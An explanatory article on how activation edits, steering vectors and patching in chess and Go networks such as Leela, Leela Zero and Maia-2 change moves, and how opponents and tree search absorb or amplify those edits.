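# Editing the activations of chess and Go agents when the opponent responds

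## How an edit inside a game-playing network reaches the board

Activation editing changes what a neural network does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. Researchers use such edits mainly to learn how a network works. If a pattern of numbers represents a pawn on c2, or a strong player, then changing that pattern should change the output in a way they can predict. Chess and Go suit this work because the rules determine which moves are legal, engines can grade any move, and every game has a result.

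A game also has an opponent, who sees only the moves. When an edit changes the agent's move, the opponent responds to the new move, and the agent must then play from a position it might never have reached otherwise. Most of what researchers know about activation edits comes from tests that stop before the opponent responds.

### The players

The strongest neural players follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained on chess, Go and shogi by having it play against itself. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program with this design, and Leela Zero and KataGo are similar programs for Go. Each uses a network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives a probability to each legal move, and the value head estimates the result of the game. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) describes Leela Zero's policy head as having 362 outputs, one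 for each point of the board and one for passing, and its value head as giving a single number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Leela Chess Zero's current value head gives separate estimates for a win, a draw and a loss.

In competition, neither head picks the move alone. Both guide Monte Carlo tree search, or tree search, which explores possible continuations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela's search uses the policy head to choose which moves to explore and the value head to score the positions it reaches. Moves with a higher probability or a better score receive more visits, where a visit is one pass of the search through a position. The engine then plays the most visited move. Leela Zero used up to 1,600 search steps per move in training, and its users often allowed it millions in a real game. Leela Zero's development stopped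 in 2021, but Leela is still near the top of computer chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 Elo to Leela and led to tournament victories over Stockfish, the perennial champion. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score.

Anyone can switch the search off and have the same network play the move its policy head rates highest. The network plays worse this way but is still strong. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, put one Leela network without search above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Sandmann and colleagues later ran the same network there, with some randomness in its opening moves, and obtained ratings between 2099 and 2306 depending on the time control. Du cites a 2022 estimate that KataGo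 without search plays at roughly the level of a top-100 European player. Interpretability researchers mostly study networks without search, because one pass through the network is much easier to trace than a search that calls it thousands of times. Jenner and colleagues used only the policy network, as did Cruz (2025) in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and Du also left out the search.

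Maia-2 also plays without search, but it learned from human games rather than self-play. It takes a rating as one of its inputs and is trained to predict the move a person with that rating would make, including mistakes.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games written as text. The models were given no board or rules and were trained only to predict the next character. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the lowest level of Stockfish 16, which he rates at about 1300 Elo. Such a model has no value head or search. It also has no filter on its moves, so a clumsy edit can make it write an illegal move or gibberish, which an engine that chooses among legal moves cannot do.

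### Reading the activations and changing them

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute as they turn input into output. The newer Leela networks and Karvonen's models are transformers, in which each layer updates a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Leela keeps a separate list for each of the 64 squares, with 768 numbers per square in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Karvonen's models keep 512 numbers for each character of the transcript.

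A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. Karvonen trained one for each square, with thirteen possible answers (empty, or one of the twelve kinds of piece), and the best set identified a square's contents 99.6% of the time. Probes on an untrained network of the same shape were right about 75% of the time, which is a fair baseline because much of a chessboard is easy to guess.

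A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, warned that their own probes could measure only correlation. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found a clear example in Maia-2. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, and the average accuracy of about 96% barely changed as they varied the rating input from novice to expert. The concepts remained just as readable in positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones.

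To show that a network uses certain information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output. In one method, activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two slightly different positions (with one piece moved, say) and copies a chosen part of the activations from one run into the other. If the output changes a great deal, the copied part carried information that mattered. Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time in puzzles that Leela solves, and found that the square where a piece would land two turns later was unusually important. Patching that square in the tenth layer lowered the odds of the correct move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%.

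Patching needs a second run to copy from, which ties it to a single position. A steering vector is more portable. It is a fixed direction v, which the experimenter adds to the activations h at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the direction. Sandmann and colleagues scale v to the average length of the activations, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half that length. The remaining layers then process h′ as if the network had computed it. Karvonen points out that adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing one of the layer's bias terms. The edit therefore requires no extra computation, and an experimenter can leave it on for every move of a game.

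There are several ways to find v. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for skill. He also took directions from his probes. To delete a white pawn on c2 from the model's internal board, for example, he subtracted the c2 probe's direction for a pawn. After such edits, 92% of the larger model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without the edit. Sandmann and colleagues used gradients, which point in the direction that most increases a measured preference, such as a preference for moves that make the player's own king safer.

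Sparse autoencoders supply directions that nobody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which trained them on chess and Othello models, writes this as

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

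where x is the activation vector, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active (usually zero), and b is a constant. Researchers then look at the positions in which a feature is most active and try to work out what it stands for. To edit with it, they put its direction in place of v. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, worked with close relatives of sparse autoencoders in Leela, and multiplied each feature's direction by its current activity, so that α = −1 removes the feature. In one position White could give mate at once by taking on h7 with the queen, yet Leela's policy head gave the move only 28.8%. Removing a feature that marks the player's own pawns, on the single square g2, raised that to 90.6%.

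### The game as a loop

Let sₜ be the position before the edited agent's turn t. The agent chooses a move aₜ, the opponent answers with bₜ, and the two moves together produce the next position:

sₜ → aₜ → bₜ → sₜ₊₁

The edit directly affects only the choice of move aₜ. Once it changes a move, it also acts indirectly, because every later position depends on what the agent played and how the opponent answered. The unedited agent might never have reached those positions, and the data used to fit the steering vector may not include similar ones. Some networks also receive earlier moves as part of their input. Leela Zero's input includes the stones from the last eight time steps, and a transcript model reads every move played so far.

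An edit that changes no move has no effect on the game, however much it changes the activations. In the position with the mate on h7, Lin and colleagues also blocked part of the signal from White's bishop, which lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%. But another capture was already the most likely move at 35.8%, so an agent that always plays the most likely move would have missed the mate even without the edit. Agents that sample moves from the policy head's probabilities, or that search, can respond to smaller changes.

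Part of this loop exists without an opponent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes steering vectors that pull an agent towards one corner of a maze, where each altered step also leads to a new position. In chess and Go, an opponent chooses bₜ, usually in order to win, and these replies can enlarge, cancel or reverse the effect of the edit. They enlarge it when they turn a slightly inferior move into a lost game. They cancel it when the game returns to the result that the unedited agent would have had, perhaps because the opponent fails to punish the altered move. They reverse it when an edit that improves the agent's moves on test positions makes it score worse in games, or when an edit that worsens its moves makes it score better.

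### Position tests and full-game tests

A position test compares the outputs of the edited and unedited agents on the same positions. In a full-game test, the edited agent plays on against an opponent that responds to its moves.

One of the puzzles in Jenner and colleagues shows how an edit could succeed in a position test but fail in a game. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with a pawn, after which White moves a rook to h4 and gives mate. Suppose an edit meant to encourage sacrifices moves the knight sacrifice from second place to first. A position test on the starting position counts this as a success. In a game, the edit is still active on the next turn, when White is a knight down and has to find the quiet-looking rook move. If the edit now favours another sacrifice, White misses the mate after giving up the knight. Nobody has reported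 this happening in this puzzle, but the position test would not rule it out.

Black has only one reply here, so an experimenter could script it, as some tests do. Sandmann and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the network found all of its side's moves in the winning line, or gave mate some other way. For Hex, a board game about connecting two edges, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes forced sequences in which an unedited AlphaZero-style agent wins if it uses a given concept and loses otherwise. These tests cover more than a single move, but the experimenters chose the positions because the replies are forced. In an ordinary middlegame, the opponent may have thirty legal moves and can choose the one that is worst for the edited agent.

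It makes sense to test an edit on fixed positions first, because any difference in the output then comes from the edit, and thousands of positions take little computing time. Engines can also score each move. On their selected positions, Jiao and colleagues found that steering with sparse autoencoder features cut Maia-2's average loss per move from 225 to 161 centipawns (a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn) and raised its rate of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 42.7%. Engine scores take the opponent's replies into account, but they assume strong play from both sides after the move, and the edited agent may not play that well.

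Researchers have tested most published edits of game-playing networks only on individual positions. This is true of the edits by Jiao, Lin, Jenner and their colleagues, by Cruz and by Du, and of Karvonen's piece deletions, which he tried on 5,000 positions. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, likewise judged edits to a chess transformer by whether its outputs stayed valid. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela only on puzzles, although for another part of the same paper they ran a full tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers.

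That tournament tested a very crude edit in full games, since cutting the network off amounts to zeroing whatever the later layers would add. The result shows that selected positions can mislead. Sandmann and colleagues had collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gives the right move and the final output does not. On those puzzles the late layers look harmful. But in the tournament, removing just the last layer lowered the network's rating from 2268 Elo to 1670, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score about 3%.

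Karvonen's 2024 experiment is still the most straightforward full-game test of a steering vector. His models played thousands of games against Stockfish with the skill direction added or subtracted. Stockfish did not adapt to the edit. Research on opponents that adapt to a particular agent, such as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), has tested them against unedited KataGo networks.

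## What concept and plan edits do to the next move

Researchers have run position tests on edits that change what the network represents about the current board, interfere with its calculation of future moves, or alter the weight it gives to considerations such as safety. Many of these edits change the next move as intended. How much they show about a full game varies, because some only make sense on a board different from the one the opponent is playing on, and others have been tried only in positions where the opponent has little choice.

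### Removing a piece from the internal board

Work on editing a network's internal representation of a game board began with Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves without giving it the board or the rules. They trained probes to read the board from the activations, then used gradient descent to change the activations so that they encoded a different board. The model's next moves were mostly legal on the new board, even though the moves in its input led to the original one.

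Those probes were nonlinear, which made the edits awkward. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes also work if they classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, so an experimenter can edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector. Both results came from a model trained on randomly generated games. Karvonen notes that the same techniques worked poorly on a model trained on human games. He suspected that the human dataset of about 133,000 games was too small, and this was one reason he moved to chess, where millions of games are available.

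In his piece deletions, he always removed the piece the chess model was about to move and left the transcript unchanged. The unedited model made so few legal moves on the altered board because it kept outputting moves for the missing piece. With the edit, the smaller model reached 90.4% legal moves there, close to the larger model's 92%.

The edit could also affect other pieces. In one example, Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2 and read the board again with the probes. The c2 pawn was gone, but the other pawns had become less distinct. Success also depended heavily on the layer. When he edited a single layer of the smaller model, the success rate was 7.7% at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last. Choosing the best edit strength for each move raised the success rate to about 98%, so some of the remaining failures came from using the same strength for every move.

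For a game, the edited model's performance on the real board matters more, because the opponent plays on that board. Its share of legal moves there fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, typically because it moved a piece onto the square where its own "deleted" pawn still stood. About one move in seven would be illegal, and the model would presumably be slow to defend that pawn because it no longer represents it. The edit is good evidence that the model uses its internal board, but it was not meant to help the model play, and a full-game test would mostly measure how much the edit harms play.

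### Changing a judgement about a ladder in Go

Du's work on Leela Zero concerned judging how a ladder will end. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture some stones on every move, and the defender's only escape runs diagonally across the board in a staircase. If the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures all the defender's stones in it. The defender usually escapes if one of their stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the staircase's path. The breaker can be far from where the ladder starts, so a network has to connect distant parts of the board to judge the first move correctly.

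Du built 50 pairs of positions that were identical apart from the breaker. Leela Zero's policy head gave the ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one. Each of Leela Zero's layers has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full difference in log probability, roughly enough to take the ladder move from 40% down to 6%. The next most influential channel accounted for 15.7%.

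Editing only 1,805 numbers (five layers of 19 × 19) was enough to make the network reject a ladder that works, but the result covers a narrow set of positions. All the ladders ran from the upper right to the lower left, and Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for the other three directions. The breaker was always a single stone, the simplest kind.

The harm in a game would also depend on which way the judgement changed. Rejecting a ladder that works may lose little more than an opportunity. Starting one that fails is usually much worse, because the attacker adds a stone to the chase every turn and the defender's escape leaves those stones full of weaknesses. Du's patching tested only the rejection of working ladders, and only for the first move.

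### Interfering with a plan

In chess, this question becomes whether a network that picks a move in a single pass takes its own later moves into account. Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence in positions where looking ahead was most likely to matter. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the main network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. For each patching experiment, they chose an altered position that changed the main network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. This made it more likely that the difference depended on calculation and not on something obvious about the position.

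Effects are measured in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the landing square of the player's later move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to about 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, reduced them by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

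They then traced how this information reaches the decision. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much information each square takes from every square. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting the single weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

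In another experiment, Jenner and colleagues blocked the network from computing what a piece would do after its later move. If the plan was to bring a rook to h4, for example, they cut the connections from h4 in the heads that follow rook moves. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used in this experiment, while cutting the heads for other pieces had little effect. Together, these results are convincing evidence that the plan influences the move. They don't show that an experimenter can install a chosen plan, because all of these edits remove information.

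*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* comes somewhat closer to that. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela was split about evenly between two good first moves. Each move began a different line, and the player's pieces would land on four different squares across the two lines. Patching the first square of one line made the network favour the other line, as expected. Patching the later square of one line often did the same. Editing a move that the player would make only after the opponent's reply can therefore change which line the network starts. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one solution.

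Cruz also found traces of later moves in the plan, the player's own third and fourth, which are the fifth and seventh counting both sides. The seventh was close to the limit, and probes could read it only weakly. The effect of a later square depended strongly on the pattern of the moves. It was large when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's previous move, as happens when the opponent accepts a sacrifice. It was weak when the player's next move was a recapture on the square of the reply. The main attention head was most active when the line ended in checkmate, and a different head contributed more when it did not. The effect of an edit left on for a whole game should therefore vary from move to move, even when the opponent does nothing unusual.

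Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the opponent's reply was not similarly important, and Cruz found no group of puzzles in which a separate square for the opponent's first or second reply had a significant direct effect. Probes could still read those replies from the activations, so the information is there, perhaps in a form that patching one square at a time does not detect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network may not make the first move look any worse. If the replies are mostly obvious, the puzzles leave open how the network represents a reply when several are plausible, as is usual in a game.

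*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a single-author preprint, provides a contrast from a language model. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves after a series of "latent thoughts", which are activation vectors that the model feeds back to itself as input without turning them into words. Many researchers assume that such vectors work as a scratchpad. If they do, overwriting them should change the move much as patching Leela's squares does.

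Replacing the model's thoughts with one fixed vector, or adding random noise of matching size, hardly changed performance. Removing them lowered it slightly. Only replacing them with exact zeros did serious harm, reducing the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. Kshirsagar concludes that the training had improved the model's weights, and that the model used little information from the thoughts while it played. But the model was weak. Even after reinforcement learning, only 61% of its moves were legal, so the result may not hold for a stronger player whose thoughts contain more useful information.

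A vector of zeros contains no chess idea, yet it changed the output more than anything else, probably because no such input appeared in training. A large effect in the other experiments may therefore also mean only that the edit disrupted the model. Researchers need to compare each edit with an equally large one that has no particular meaning.

### Making Leela less cautious

Sandmann and colleagues included such a comparison in the most thorough test so far of a concept edit in a chess network. They were trying to explain why Leela's final output misses some puzzles that an intermediate layer gets right, which they call forgotten puzzles. To check whether the network had failed to calculate future moves, they repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these positions. They found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects, so the network was still calculating the winning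 line even though it then chose a different move. In one puzzle, zeroing the same attention weight cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

What it chose was usually safer. In their main collection of forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network preferred a quiet move. To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues took chess concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose evaluation consists of separate hand-written terms for things like king safety and threats. For a concept c in position s, they defined the network's preference as

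Δc = Σₘ π(m) [c(sₘ) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability that the policy head gives to move m, and sₘ is the position after that move. If Δc is high for king safety, the network tends to choose moves that make its own king safer. Reading the policy at each layer in turn, they found that early and middle layers leaned towards attack and that the late layers shifted towards defence.

The steering vector came from the gradient of Δc with respect to the activations h. They averaged the gradient over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines and over all 64 squares, then scaled the result to length 1:

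v = E[∇ₕ Δc] / ‖E[∇ₕ Δc]‖

This gives one vector per concept and layer, which is added to the activations at every square. Activation length varies widely between layers, so if the added vector weren't scaled to the average length at each layer, the same α would change the activations proportionally much more in some layers than in others.

Sandmann and colleagues tried twelve strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, at every layer, on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. With so many combinations, one will look good by luck, so they chose the strength on half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. They also put 50 random vectors through the same procedure.

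The best results came from layer 13, just before the final layer, where a vector that reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. At a fixed strength of −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before the edit and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it. Vectors for the player's own threats and for the weakness of the opponent's king did nearly as well at their best layers, and all three did far better than the average random vector. A vector for the player's own king safety helped only in the last layers.

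The random vectors rule out that any disturbance of this size would have helped. But the vector for the opponent's threats may not represent threats as a chess player understands them. It might just make forcing moves (captures, checks and sacrifices) more likely, and nearly all the forgotten puzzles have solutions of that kind. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each concept distinguishes forcing moves from others. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles at layer 13. But the vector for the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicts, by a wider margin than any of the other 30 concepts they compared. A general increase in forcing moves therefore probably explains only part of the gain.

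Steering much earlier worked almost as well. At layer 2, the vector for the opponent's king weakness brought the solve rate to 92.1%, though it spoiled 186 puzzles instead of 129. Sandmann and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles that this edit recovered and tracked them through the later layers. About three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer. The early edit therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the late shift towards safety, and to have done little to help the network find better moves.

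Stockfish's terms limit this method to concepts that somebody has already written down. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate the continuations its tree search preferred from those it rejected. They kept the directions whose concepts seemed new to human chess and possible to teach. Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving similar ones. This suggests that the directions capture something real about good moves. The main test measured what people could learn, so it gives little indication of how AlphaZero would play with one of the directions added to its activations.

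### Why a solved puzzle is not a won game

A gain of nearly four percentage points on 10,000 puzzles may not mean that the agent has become a stronger player, for several reasons. The most obvious is that the opponent in a puzzle follows a script, with one listed reply to each correct move. In a real game, a human or an engine could decline a sacrifice, or choose a slightly worse defence that leads to a more confusing position.

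The way researchers select puzzles makes this worse. Sandmann and colleagues kept only forgotten puzzles in which a weaker network gave the opponent's scripted reply a probability above 70%, so that the line was forcing, and the full network gave each of the player's later moves more than 50% once the earlier ones had been played. These filters are sensible for studying whether the network calculates ahead, but they affect how to interpret the 71.7% recovery rate. It comes from positions where the reply is fairly obvious and the edit only has to get the first move played, because the unedited network can already finish the line.

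Every puzzle also contains a winning move, and the solver knows that one exists. The move is often a sacrifice or an attack, because a puzzle that could be solved with a natural developing move would be too easy. Sandmann and colleagues make the same point, describing puzzles as "adversarial by construction". In the general set of 10,000, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones. In an ordinary middlegame most sacrifices simply lose a piece, and Leela presumably learned to be cautious because caution usually works.

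Whether the edit helps overall depends on how often the unedited network goes wrong. The edit fixed about 45% of the puzzles that the network had failed (519 of roughly 1,144) and made it fail about 1.5% of those it had solved (129 of roughly 8,856). If both rates held for other positions, the edit would gain more correct moves than it lost only where the unedited network goes wrong more than about 3% of the time. The unedited network failed 11.4% of the puzzles.

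The rates would almost certainly be different in a game, and probably less favourable. Many mistakes in ordinary play have nothing to do with excessive caution, so this edit would fix fewer of them. It could also spoil more good moves, because in quiet positions the edited agent would have many more chances to choose an attack that does not work. However, many ordinary positions have several good moves, and replacing one with another does no harm. Counting correct moves also treats every error alike, although overlooking a small advantage is much less serious than giving away a rook.

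It is quite possible that an edit which improves puzzle results makes ordinary play worse. The published results don't settle this, because Sandmann and colleagues report only puzzle results for the steered network. The closest full-game evidence is Karvonen's test of a skill vector, but that used a much weaker model and a vector meant to raise playing strength in general. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Sandmann and colleagues already ran a tournament between unsteered networks in which each pair played from 200 standard openings, with each side taking White once. Entering the steered and unsteered networks in the same kind of tournament would show whether the bolder of the two scores more points.

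## How tree search absorbs or strengthens an edit

Researchers tested nearly all the edits described so far without tree search, which can override the network's first choice after evaluating the positions that follow. How much of an edit's effect remains after search depends largely on whether the edit changes the output of the policy head or the value head.

### One visit, step by step

A search starts from the position on the board, the root of the tree. For every legal move it stores three numbers. The prior, P, is the probability that the policy head gives the move. The visit count, n, is how often the search has tried it. Q is the average value of all the positions evaluated below the move, from −1 (a certain loss for the player making the move) to +1 (a certain win). Sandmann and colleagues give the rule by which Leela chooses a path through the tree. At each position, a visit takes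 the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of visits to all moves in that position together, and c sets how much the prior counts. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

The visit continues down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not evaluated, where the network runs once. Its policy head supplies the priors for the next moves, and its value head estimates the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. The search carries this estimate back up the tree and averages it into the Q of every move on the path. It flips the sign at each step, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

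Leela scores checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule exactly, without the network. The network evaluates all other new positions, so an edit left on during the search can affect every one of those evaluations. Both of Leela's heads read from the same transformer, so a steering vector added there will usually change both outputs. The search uses the two outputs very differently, so it is easier to consider them separately.

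### Edits to the policy head

In a hypothetical position with two legal moves, move A is better, with Q = 0.10, and move B has Q = 0. The unedited policy head gives A a prior of 0.8 and B 0.2. An edit swaps these priors, so without search the edited agent plays B.

With search, the visits settle where the two moves have about the same score. If c is 1.5, which is close to Leela's starting value of 1.745, then after 100 visits A has about 35 and B about 65:

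A: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 10 / 36 ≈ 0.18

B: 0 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 10 / 66 ≈ 0.18

The agent still plays B. But A's share rises to about 67% at 1,000 visits and 88% at 10,000, so a longer search plays the better move despite the edit. A overtakes B at roughly 320 visits. In general, the better move takes the lead at about

N ≈ [2c(P_B − P_A) / (Q_A − Q_B)]²

Search corrects blunders caused by a policy edit almost at once, but small mistakes very slowly. If A were better by 0.50 in value, it would take the lead after about 13 visits, but it would need about 8,100 if it were better by only 0.02.

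Unlike this example, a real search has to estimate the Q values as it goes. In Leela, c also grows slowly with the number of visits, which prolongs the influence of the prior, but the default settings flatten the priors before the search uses them. In the two-move example, a probability of 80% would enter the search as about 73%.

No one seems to have published an experiment that runs a tree search with a steering vector switched on. The closest test is another experiment by Sandmann and colleagues, who crudely edited only the policy. They ran Leela's search with the normal network, and again with the policy head reading the penultimate layer's activations, as if the last layer had added nothing. The value head still used the full network.

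They tried both versions on the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the full network gets wrong, and on 23,601 puzzles that it solves. The table shows how often the engine played the first move of the solution. With one node, the engine plays the policy head's top choice.

| Puzzles | Policy read from | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
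| Forgotten | Penultimate layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Penultimate layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

Without search, reading the policy from the penultimate layer gains 44 percentage points on the forgotten puzzles and loses 23 on the solved ones. A search of eight nodes removes nearly all of the loss. The gain shrinks more slowly, but by 800 nodes it is less than one point.

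In the previous section's experiment, steering against caution recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles without search. The unedited engine finds the first move in 78.3% of them with a search of only 32 nodes. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the steering test required the whole winning line. Still, a very small search achieves most of what the steering vector did on these puzzles, and it is unclear whether the vector would add anything to a large search.

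Puzzles are close to the best case for the search, however, because their single winning move makes the gap in Q large. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head also gave the player a better chance of winning from the start after the correct move than after the move the policy head preferred. In a quiet middlegame, where several moves are almost equally good, the effect of the same policy edit would probably last much longer.

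It also survives when the search is too small for the number of legal moves. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) briefly trained AlphaZero-style agents on 9×9 Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row) and 19×19 Go, then tested them with 32 simulations per move. The Go agent made the necessary defensive move in only 0.6% of the positions that had one. Tactical moves received 0.3% of the policy head's probability and 0.3% of the search visits, so the search did not correct the policy. In Gomoku, which has a smaller board, the search doubled the share of tactical moves from 2.5% to 5.0%.

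Li and colleagues then added a rule-based module that changed the priors at the root without changing the network. The agents made the required move 100% of the time in Gomoku and 99.4% in Go, but this success was guaranteed by design, because this version of the module also removed every other move from the root whenever a forcing move existed. Agents that used the module only during training found the defence in 26.3% of Gomoku positions and 33.8% of Go positions once it was switched off, compared with 13.8% and 0.6% for agents trained without it. AlphaZero trains its policy head to match the visit counts of its own search, so the altered priors gradually affected the weights. Agents trained with a gentler module, which raised the priors of tactical moves without removing any others, learned almost as much. An activation edit left on during self-play training might become permanent in the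 same way.

An edit that pushes a good move's prior close to zero can keep a much larger search from visiting the move. Leela has no Q for a move it has never visited, so it uses a default somewhat below the value of the current position. Suppose this default is 0.33 below the leading move's Q, roughly as in Leela's standard settings, and c is again 1.5. A move with a prior of 1% then gets its first visit after about 700 visits to the position, and a move with a prior of 0.1% after about 50,000.

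If two moves have the same Q, the search divides its visits between them in proportion to their priors, however long it runs, so it never corrects the prior. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex that searched 64 nodes per move. During training, the search began to pass tests of useful concepts before the policy network could pass them alone. The search was evidently making up for concepts that the policy lacked, much as it might for a concept that an edit had removed, though the study made no edits. But by the end of training, the agent still wasted moves in 25% of the tests that involved dead or captured cells, which neither player should fill. In one nearly won position, most moves had a value above 0.98, which gave the search almost no basis for choosing the quick win, and the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

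Wasting a move in a won game does no harm. But many opening moves are also nearly equal in value, so a policy edit could decide which one the agent plays, even under a deep search. The edited agent may then play a different kind of game from the unedited one without making a mistake that would show in the policy or value head's output.

### Edits to the value head

Suppose instead that the priors in the example stay at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and an edit to the value head raises B's Q from 0 to 0.20 while A's stays at 0.10. B now has the higher Q and the lower prior, the reverse of the policy edit. It gets about 35% of the visits in a search of 100, 67% in one of 1,000 and 88% in one of 10,000, so a short search still plays A because of its higher prior, but a long search plays B.

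| Share of visits to B, the worse move | 100 visits | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| Policy edit: B's prior rises to 0.8 | 65% | 33% | 12% |
| Value edit: B's Q rises to 0.20 | 35% | 67% | 88% |
| Both | 88% | 93% | 97% |

The last row may be the most realistic for a steering vector in the shared layers, if it pushes both heads towards the same move. The agent then plays B at every search budget, and searching longer only strengthens that choice. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that AlphaZero's search improves on the policy head because it concentrates visits on the root moves with the highest Q. If the edit has distorted Q, the same mechanism concentrates visits on the wrong move.

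One might expect the averaging in Q to dilute the edit. This is true of random errors. The original AlphaZero paper for chess, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), argues that the network's evaluation errors tend to cancel when the search averages over a large subtree. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method of chess engines, instead passes the biggest errors up to the root. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, write the average after n evaluations of a move as

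Q = μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

where μ is the true value and each δ is the error of one evaluation. If the errors fluctuate around zero, the second term shrinks and the search converges on the best move. If an edit adds 0.20 to every evaluation below B, the second term stays at 0.20 forever.

Guei and colleagues studied MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that predicts the consequences of moves with a learned model instead of the rules. Its predictions become less accurate the further ahead it looks. In 9×9 Go, the value estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging over several steps reduced the error substantially. In the Atari game Pong, averaging made almost no difference, which they take to mean that the estimates were consistently off in one direction. An edited value head could well behave more like the Pong case, with errors that averaging does little to reduce.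 More search made MuZero stronger in Go and Gomoku, but in two other Atari games, Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell when the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest accumulated value errors as a possible cause.

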